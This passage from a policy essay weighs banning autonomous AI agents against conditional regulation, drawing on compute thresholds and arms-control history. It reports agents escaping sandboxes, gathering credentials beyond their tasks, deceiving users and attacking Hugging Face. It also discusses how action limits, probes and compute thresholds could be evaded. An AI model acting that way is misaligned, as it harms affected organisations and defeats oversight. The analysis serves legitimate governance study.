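The cooperation between OpenAI's agents is probably the best evidence for this view. They divided up the work and achieved things that none could have done alone. Some stopped their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might help the group. Cohen and colleagues predict something similar from long-term planners, because more control helps with almost any goal. But the agents were still trying to pass a test, and some refused to take part.

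Supporters of conditions think ordinary precautions would have prevented these failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that OpenAI's incident was mostly a failure of containment, and that long-established security practices still decide how such cases turn out. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A code library's automatic checks and a sceptical maintainer both helped to limit an attack, though neither was there to stop rogue AI.

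This view fits Anthropic's and AISI's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had isolated its agents and tested the sandbox, but the agents still got out. Monitoring might have caught them in time, but OpenAI had not used it in these tests, even though it already monitored most of its internal coding agents. If expert organisations leave out precautions they already have, there is a good case for making those precautions compulsory and having outsiders check them, but also reason to doubt that less careful operators would follow the rules.

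The evidence on whether more capable models are more dangerous is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training can therefore make misbehaviour less common even as models become more capable. Total harm could still rise, because three times as many runs with the newer models would produce slightly more harmful runs than before, and a more capable agent can do more damage in each.

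Which laws would have helped also depends on where the incidents happened. The most serious ones happened inside companies and a government laboratory, with models or settings that the public could not use. A ban on selling autonomous agents would not have prevented them, but a development ban or strict conditions on testing might have. The failures in ordinary use did far too little harm to justify banning all agents, though they support limiting what agents can delete or publish without approval.

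Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to calling these agents rogue. He considers the word "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The article also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape, and that none of the companies has faced punishment.

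### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of known incidents does not show how often agents fail. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, apparently nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five. Neither rate applies to ordinary use. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the model no reason to look beyond the exercise, while AISI's combined a very hard task with open internet access and disabled filters. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

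Collections of incidents don't show how often agents fail, because they don't include the total number of runs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that counted 698 cases of apparent scheming in transcripts people shared on X and found a fivefold rise in six months. Wider use of agents or more interest in posting about their failures could also produce that rise.

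The incident rate is the number of known incidents divided by the share of incidents that become known, and then by the number of runs. If METR's 44 cases were half of all incidents in a million runs, the rate would be 88 per million. If they were 1% of all incidents in a billion runs, it would be 4.4 per million. Nobody knows either the share or the number of runs.

The share of failures that are detected could be small. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, and AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds. Any count is most likely to miss the agents that are best at hiding what they do.

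*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares incident reporting for AI agents with that in aviation and health care, where formal systems collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To calculate incident rates, investigators would also need to know how many runs had no incidents, and mostly only developers and operators have that information.

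Even complete records would cover only existing agents. Krueger's case for a ban concerns future agents that are more capable, and a low rate of small failures today would be weak evidence of how likely such an agent is to cause a catastrophe.

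## Could a ban be defined and enforced?

A ban on future agents would help only if officials could tell which systems it covered and stop people from building or running them. Krueger thinks a ban would be easier to enforce than conditions, mainly because inspectors would have less to check. He is probably right about training large new models, which requires data centres that are hard to hide. A ban on agents themselves would be much harder to enforce, because people can assemble them from models they already have.

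### Why the line is hard to draw

A model's abilities depend partly on its scaffolding. The benchmark PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model, a small part of AI research. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without special scaffolding and 44.7% inside Locus, a system from the company Intology, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

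Suppose a law forbade any system that scored above 40% on this test. Anthropic could legally sell Opus 5, but a customer could break the law by running it inside Locus. A regulator could test each model with the best scaffolding available, but someone might publish better scaffolding a month later, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that the regulator has already approved. If the law instead applied to the whole system as it runs, officials would have to find out what people do with their models, and Krueger expects that kind of rule to fail.

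Lawmakers need a measure that is simple enough to put in a statute and corresponds reasonably closely to the danger. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the time an agent runs without human involvement, and signs of agency inside the model.

### Limits on training compute

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical limits and would prohibit training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. It would also regulate clusters as small as 16 H100 chips.

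Inspectors can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they run, even before the model exists. But training compute is a poor predictor of what the finished model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points on this score. The table compares four models with the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

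| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Score | Above the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. It nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing power, although the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. A ban that relied only on this threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, though the EU can also impose its stricter duties on other grounds.

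A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

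Developers could deliberately stay below a limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques for doing so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. None of the existing legal thresholds the paper examines counts the computing used to run the model. Fine-tuning is also easy to miss because it typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

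### Limits on autonomous operation

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, reasons that developers can remove actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon, but that thousands of harmless-looking actions could still add up to a catastrophe. Because nobody can list every state of the world that might lead to one, the rule counts actions regardless of the circumstances.

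Regulators would raise the limit to T actions once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent can take, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. The agent would count its actions and shut down when it reached the limit.

Osogami considered limiting the computing power an agent uses while it runs, but found such a limit too hard to define. For example, one agent can store the results of its reasoning for another to use later, so it is unclear where a single run begins and ends.

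Counting actions has a similar problem. An agent might write a program that sends 1,000 emails and then run it. That could count as two actions or as more than 1,000. Under Osogami's proposal, the developer defines the measure, subject to the regulator's review. A company could also have a person click "continue" every 50 actions without reading anything.

Several agents could divide a long task between them, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

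The evidence could mislead regulators too. Osogami notes that an agent might behave well until a particular date. By the same logic, an agent that turned harmful at its 1,000th action would have a perfect record after 999, and the rule would then allow the 1,000th. Longer trials would not help, because they would all stop before the harmful action. Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research and accepts that malicious users could get around it.

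### Limits on measured agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside the model. They divide it into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. A highly intelligent system could score low on all three.

The method uses probes, simple programs trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers would record that activity while the model worked through tasks that called for different levels of a trait, such as persistence, and train a probe to tell the levels apart. Operators could then use the same pattern to control the trait. They would set persistence on a scale from −1 to 1, and software would adjust the model's internal activity until the probe's reading matched.

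Regulators could set different limits on agency for different industries, and a hard ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Boddy and Joseph think even a small chance of catastrophe could justify such a ceiling. Their method of measuring agency uses a probe, which might detect it even when a model gives misleading answers in a test.

The method is still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph say that researchers need to test it on different kinds of agents. Scaffolding could also defeat it. If a model with low persistence stops after one failed attempt, a short program can restart it with the same goal and a note of what went wrong. The model would pass the test even though the whole system would keep trying for hours. Someone with a copy of the weights could also remove the control.

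Action counts and probes are arguably closer than training compute to what makes an agent dangerous, but officials can check them only with access to the running system. These two measures therefore suit conditional regulation better than a ban, because a licensed company can provide that access and someone secretly running a banned agent won't. Inspectors can check for large-scale training without that access, by looking for the chips and electricity it needs.

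### Why chips are easier to control than models

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could reach most of the supply by regulating these five. But they rent much of it out, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, so monitoring only the laboratories would probably miss most of it.

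Models spread much more easily than chips. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. In hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, about twice the gap on public ones, so public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and judged that it was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

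A model some months behind the most advanced ones can still do harm. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Open models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones, and users can easily bypass their safeguards because no company controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

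Conditional regulation is also hard to apply to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not cover them. It also reports that Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A ban on open-weight models would therefore take away a tool that defenders use.

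A ban on training could stop open models from catching up, because their developers need large clusters too. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 would need more than 11 years to train a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch. But fine-tuning the existing model with 1% of that computation would take the same cluster about six weeks. Inspectors who shut down every large cluster could therefore prevent new frontier models, but not new versions of existing ones.

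A comment under *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* objects that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty has no way to catch decentralised training, in which many small clusters work together over the internet. In theory, a thousand sites with 15 chips each could train Kimi K2.5 in under five days. Slow connections would greatly lengthen the training, and someone would have to obtain 15,000 chips without attracting attention. A government seems more likely to manage this than a criminal group.

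Delay makes a ban less effective. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models released a year or less earlier. If that continues, a capability that needs a data centre when negotiations begin could be running on home computers by the time a treaty takes effect. The treaty could still stop developers from building more powerful models, but people would already have models with that capability.

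### Replies to Krueger

David Manheim largely agrees with Krueger but thinks it is a mistake to set treaties against regulation, because they deal with different problems. Countries do not need a treaty to punish fraud or decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes, and no single country's laws can end a race between countries. Treaties and domestic rules also use many of the same tools, such as audits and national inspectors. Research can provide ways to measure AI, regulation can make companies use them, and treaties can give countries a reason not to cheat.

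If Manheim is right, conditions could make a later ban easier to enforce, because a government that has already registered its large clusters would know where to send inspectors. Governments could therefore build the capacity to enforce a treaty before one exists. This does not settle whether they should seek the ban first, as Krueger prefers.

A reader of *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that a pause would leave AI development to rogue actors or secret projects, whereas mandatory safety testing would keep it in visible companies with a reason to make their systems safer. The reader would require a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe) and have independent experts review it. The reader also points out that Krueger himself co-wrote an influential paper on safety cases.

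The secrecy argument is strongest against a pause that leaves the chips in place, because a government could keep training models in a military data centre and stop publishing the results. Krueger's plan would remove the chips, so a secret project would first have to hide some or build new ones. Visibility also helps only if observers understand what they see, and OpenAI missed the significance of early signs before the Hugging Face attack.

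Another objection to Krueger is that he counts political obstacles against regulation but not against a ban. A fairer comparison would include the difficulty of both adopting and enforcing each policy. Suppose a ban would cut the risk by 90% but has a 10% chance of adoption, while regulation would cut it by 30% and has a 50% chance. The expected reduction is 9% for the ban and 15% for regulation. If the ban's chance of adoption rose to 20%, its expected reduction would be 18%, more than that of regulation.

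Krueger's partial answer is that enforcement affects adoption. Governments often reject a pause because they expect their rivals to cheat, so a ban that is easy to verify might also be easier to agree on. This argument does not apply to governments that want powerful AI for its own sake.

### When bans are cheap to police and when they are not

Economists have studied a similar choice between banning an activity and taxing it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that a simple ban can be better because violations are easier to find. Their example is Sunday alcohol sales. If Sunday sales carry an extra tax, an inspector has to search a shop's records for Sunday sales logged as Saturday sales. If Sunday sales are illegal, anyone who walks past an open shop can report it.

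In one model, an enforcer gains A from a conviction and pays c to prove a violation in court. Finding an unpaid tax costs a further K, while finding a breach of a ban costs nothing. If A is 10, c is 4 and K is 8, the enforcer will pursue a breach of the ban, which costs 4 in total, but not an unpaid tax, which costs 12. The tax would be the better policy if someone enforced it, since it would let the most valuable activity continue, but if nobody will, a crude ban can be better than no control.

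Conditions on AI resemble the tax, because inspectors have to look inside a company to see whether it complied. A ban on large AI data centres resembles the Sunday ban, because an operating data centre is about as easy to spot as an open shop. A ban on autonomous agents lacks this advantage, because an illegal shopping agent may look from outside like a person using a browser, and may run on the same model as a legal chatbot. Finding violations would be costly whether the law banned agents or set conditions on them.

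Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, view bans less favourably. They object that Glaeser and Shleifer largely ignore enforcement, which governments carry out mostly by finding and punishing suppliers. The remaining suppliers charge more to cover the risk, and the higher price reduces use. How well this works depends on elasticity, the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%.

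Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs vary a lot but centre on about −0.5. If that figure held at every price, halving drug use would require the price to quadruple, so total spending would double. In a competitive market, that money pays for smuggling, hiding and punishment, so a ban that succeeds in reducing use draws more resources into the illegal trade. Becker and colleagues conclude that, when demand is this inelastic, enforcement is worthwhile only if the good's harm to society exceeds its benefit to users. A tax on legal sales, with punishment for those who evade it, would often reduce use by more.

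Nobody has reliably estimated how elastic demand for banned agents would be. Programmers who use one for 20 hours a week might pay a lot to keep it, but a legal chatbot could do part of the job, which would make demand more elastic. The supply of agents also differs from the supply of illegal drugs. Someone who already has an open-weight model can copy it for almost nothing, so punishing one supplier would do little to raise the price. But training a frontier model requires a huge investment and a visible data centre, so a ban could cut off the supply of new ones rather than just raise their price.

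Becker and colleagues also note that when the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the industry, and companies better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Something similar could happen with agents if a ban drove out the operators who take precautions.

Their reasoning supports different rules for different agents. Ordinary agents mostly do more good than harm, which favours allowing them under conditions or with a charge such as compulsory insurance. The exception for very harmful goods could apply to agents capable of causing a catastrophe, and a ban on those agents could be justified even if it was expensive to enforce.

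### How many operators a ban has to deter

An example shows how effective a ban would have to be. Suppose 1,000 operators run agents under conditional regulation. The 800 who comply cause 1 unit of harm each, and the other 200 cause 5 units each. The total harm is 800 + 1,000 = 1,800 units.

Suppose everyone who still runs an agent under a ban causes 5 units of harm, because illegal operators avoid safeguards that might expose them. If the ban deters a fraction d of the operators, the rest cause 5,000 × (1 − d) units. This is less than 1,800 only if the ban deters more than 64% of operators.

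That figure does not include the benefits people lose. The table also shows how much deterrence the ban needs if each agent brings 1 unit of benefit, and how the results change with the rate of compliance under regulation.

| Operators who comply with regulation | Harm under regulation | Deterrence needed, ignoring benefits | Deterrence needed, counting benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | More than 40% | More than 50% |
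| 80% | 1,800 | More than 64% | More than 80% |
| 95% | 1,200 | More than 76% | More than 95% |

If each agent brought 2 units of benefit, then at 80% compliance regulation would produce 200 units more benefit than harm, and no ban could do better. Even a ban that everybody obeyed would produce neither benefit nor harm.

The required deterrence rate of 64% may be achievable, because the 800 operators who obey the conditions might obey a ban as well. If they all did, only the 200 persistent violators would remain, and harm would fall to 1,000 units. With benefits left out, the ban would do worse than regulation only if more than 160 of the 800 went underground. Some might, because a ban is a greater burden on them than a safety test. Once benefits are counted, the ban would have to deter one persistent violator to make up for each of the 800 who went underground.

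These averages can mislead if a single agent could cause a catastrophe. A ban that deters 70% of operators leaves 300 of them causing 1,500 units of harm, compared with 1,800 under regulation. Suppose each illegal or non-compliant agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and agents that meet the conditions have none. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 2% under regulation, with 200 dangerous agents, and about 3% under the ban, with 300. If a catastrophe causes a million units of harm, the extra percentage point adds about 10,000 units of expected harm, far more than the 300-unit reduction in other harm under the ban.

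The result reverses if the conditions do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. All 1,000 agents are then equally dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe under regulation is about 9.5%, more than three times the chance under the ban. The comparison therefore depends much more on whether safety tests and monitoring can prevent the worst failures than on how many operators comply.

The example also treats all operators as equally able to cause a catastrophe. If causing one requires a model that only a handful of companies can train, the other operators hardly affect the risk. Governments could then concentrate on those companies and their data centres, where a ban is easiest to enforce, and allow ordinary agents subject to conditions.

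## How bans on weapons technologies have fared

A ban on the most powerful AI would have to hold between countries as well as within them, and the nearest precedents, bans on weapons, have a mixed record. In 1139 Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, and within a few decades European armies were using them widely. But armies have so far kept to a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people.

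### What makes arms control work

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as a success if it restrains governments, even if a few cheat. They argue that success depends on how desirable a ban is to governments and how feasible it is.

The desirability of a ban depends on how horrible the weapon is relative to its military value. Horribleness includes the injuries the weapon causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of an arms race. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but governments have kept them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Military value does not always outweigh horribleness, however. Poison gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops down and worsens their aim, yet most armies have given it up.

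A ban is more feasible if the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, armies can realistically comply, governments can check on each other, and only a few countries need to agree. Simple bans on a whole weapon have mostly lasted longer than rules about how to use it. Before the Second World War, governments tried to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but they abandoned both limits during the war. This supports Krueger's view that stopping a technology is easier than regulating it. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept some very complicated missile treaties for decades, probably because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

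Drafting a ban before a technology matures is risky. An 1899 declaration outlawed shells filled with poison gas, so in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise governments to define new weapons by their purpose and avoid technical details that may change. A limit on training compute depends on such a detail, and developers already have ways around it.

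They also found that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. Fear of retaliation matters more. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond in kind. The same fear could restrain the United States and China, but it would not deter someone running an illegal agent at home.

Scharre and Lamberth see two further problems with banning AI. A rule of "no AI" would be about as workable as a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization", so any ban has to pick out particular uses. And if a weapon's legality depends on its software, a government can change the software after the inspectors leave. They suggest limiting things that are easier to see and harder to change. For example, governments worried about swarms of drones that choose their own targets could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. They could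 also restrict chips.

### Telling weapons from civilian products

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features of that technology affect whether governments can agree on controls. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

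If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, they learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector checking a drone factory for forbidden armed drones might also discover weaknesses in legal ones, or a manufacturer's trade secrets. When both problems arise, governments need close inspections but also have good reason to refuse them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

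They tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which they divided into periods, giving 29 cases. The table counts the cases in which governments reached some agreement.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide use | 16 of 16, including 3 imposed on defeated countries | 1 of 5 |

The pattern is striking, but the table counts agreements without measuring whether anyone obeyed them. Vaynman and Volpe also did the scoring themselves, for both the features and the outcomes. One of the four failures in the dead zone is motor vehicles, and probably few governments ever wanted a treaty on those.

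The better evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit as satellites became more capable, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

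Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone and to face challenges they call insurmountable. They suggest that governments restrict how countries use such technologies rather than the capabilities themselves. They acknowledge that this means nobody can respond until the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for fraud or a stolen database, but not for a catastrophe.

### Biological weapons

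The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has the veto it inherited from the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, using civilian research institutes as cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

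The microbes and equipment used in such a programme also have peaceful uses, which made it easier to hide a large one for nearly two decades. A 2015 article in The Conversation counted the ban on biological weapons among the UN's very successful ones, which is too generous. Most countries seem to have complied, but many probably saw little military use for weapons that are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that releases them.

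Negotiators later drafted an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. This is the conflict that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Governments are still discussing how to strengthen the convention. Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI makes worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that the convention's future depends on its keeping pace with biological innovation.

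### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian products, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors. Members declare their weapons and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects civilian chemical plants. Chemical companies accepted the inspections after pressing for limits to protect their trade secrets. The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and they have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in 2023.

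The ban on chemical weapons has worked less well against undeclared stockpiles. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions only in May 2026, well over a year after Assad's fall, and Syria began destroying them in August, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

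An AI treaty could have the same weakness. Inspectors who visit registered data centres can confirm what a government has told them, but finding an unregistered one is mostly a job for intelligence agencies.

Russia is the other main concern. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered for Britain in November 2026, called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It cited the 2018 nerve agent attack in England, the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The convention lets police use riot control agents on crowds but forbids them as a method of warfare. Britain also raised allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan.

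So far, the OPCW's members have responded with fairly mild penalties. On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (UA.News, *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*), but it remains a member of the OPCW. The organisation is also running out of money because some members, notably the United States, have paid their dues late, and its director-general has warned that it may have to cut back its work in Syria.

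Even so, destroying the declared stockpiles was a considerable achievement, given how hard it is to tell chemical weapons technology from ordinary chemistry. Most armies no longer have chemical weapons to use in a crisis. Scharre and Lamberth think this matters because armies that enter a war with a forbidden weapon in stock are tempted to use it.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 works more like conditional regulation than a ban. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, but commits them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. They may still build reactors and enrich uranium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not making bombs.

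American officials knew in the 1950s and 1960s that a peaceful nuclear programme would bring a country most of the way to a weapon. They could often locate a plant from outside but could not tell what happened inside it, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted these because nuclear technology is largely separate from other technologies, so inspecting a reactor reveals almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union, but it also saw an advantage in showing the Soviets that it was not building a bomb, since that gave them less reason to attack.

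In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors while it was a member, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought broader powers after the programme came to light in 1991. How much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons is hard to know, because the United States and the Soviet Union also pressed other countries not to build them, and some of those countries could rely on an ally's weapons.

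The agreements between the superpowers are arguably a closer model for Krueger's deal between the United States and China. Some broke down partly over countries that had not signed them. In 2002 the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences, citing North Korea and Iran. A treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after Russian violations, and both sides had complained that it did not restrict China. A deal between two countries is easier to reach than one among a hundred, but it may not survive if a third country catches up.

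*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that AI inspectors would face problems similar to those of nuclear inspectors, such as protecting sensitive information and accounting for dual-use items across a whole country. It adds that governments would probably tolerate less cost and intrusion from AI inspections than from nuclear ones, at least until they take the danger of AI more seriously.

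### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming capable of permanently blinding soldiers on the battlefield. A protocol agreed in 1995 prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to do this. The protocol, which has no formal verification system, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

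The ban on blinding laser weapons has worked well. Scharre and Lamberth found none in service. Armies did not lack the technology, since both China and the United States had developed such lasers before the protocol took effect in 1998, according to The Conversation.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons is the best precedent for banning a technology before it spreads, but conditions were unusually favourable. The protocol is narrow. Armies can still use lasers to guide weapons or measure distances, and they can use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily and serve much the same purpose as the banned weapons. They therefore lost little by giving up permanent blinding. A ban on autonomous agents would sacrifice as little only if supervised agents or tool AI were nearly as useful, and Gwern's argument about the drawbacks of human review is a reason to think they often will not be.

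### Anti-personnel mines

Governments first tried to regulate how armies used mines. Another protocol to the 1980 convention required armies to mark minefields or keep them away from civilians. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but only 14 countries supported one at a 1995 conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions required consensus. Supporters of a ban then negotiated outside the convention. In 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring the mines. Members must report on the destruction of their stockpiles but do not have to admit inspectors.

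By 2022 governments had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and it has come under severe strain since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). They were the first countries to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, bringing the total to 162 members.

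The Mine Ban Treaty lets a country leave on six months' notice, but not while it is at war, so Ukraine could not lawfully leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, and it has since made and used new mines, including some that drones can drop. Several members have objected that the treaty does not allow a suspension.

Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these mines would equal about 30% of the number that governments had removed by 2022.

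Casualties from mines and other leftover explosives also rose in 2025, by 10%, to at least 6,929 people killed or injured. The casualty count is a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty, because about half the casualties were in two countries outside it. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 for Myanmar, which is in a civil war, and 1,602 for Syria, where refugees are returning to mined land.

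The mine ban probably failed in eastern Europe because its members' circumstances changed. In the 1990s many of them were giving up weapons they did not expect to need, but mines looked useful again with a hostile Russian army nearby. Powerful AI could also become more tempting during a crisis, and a government that feared an attack might leave an AI treaty just when the other members most wanted it to stay.

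Krueger proposes destroying the means of production, so that a country that leaves a ban would need years to catch up. The withdrawals from the landmine ban give this idea some support. Finland will have waited more than two years between giving notice and making its first mines, though Poland expects to move faster. Mines are also simple devices, and an advanced chip factory would take much longer to replace.

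### The talks on autonomous weapons

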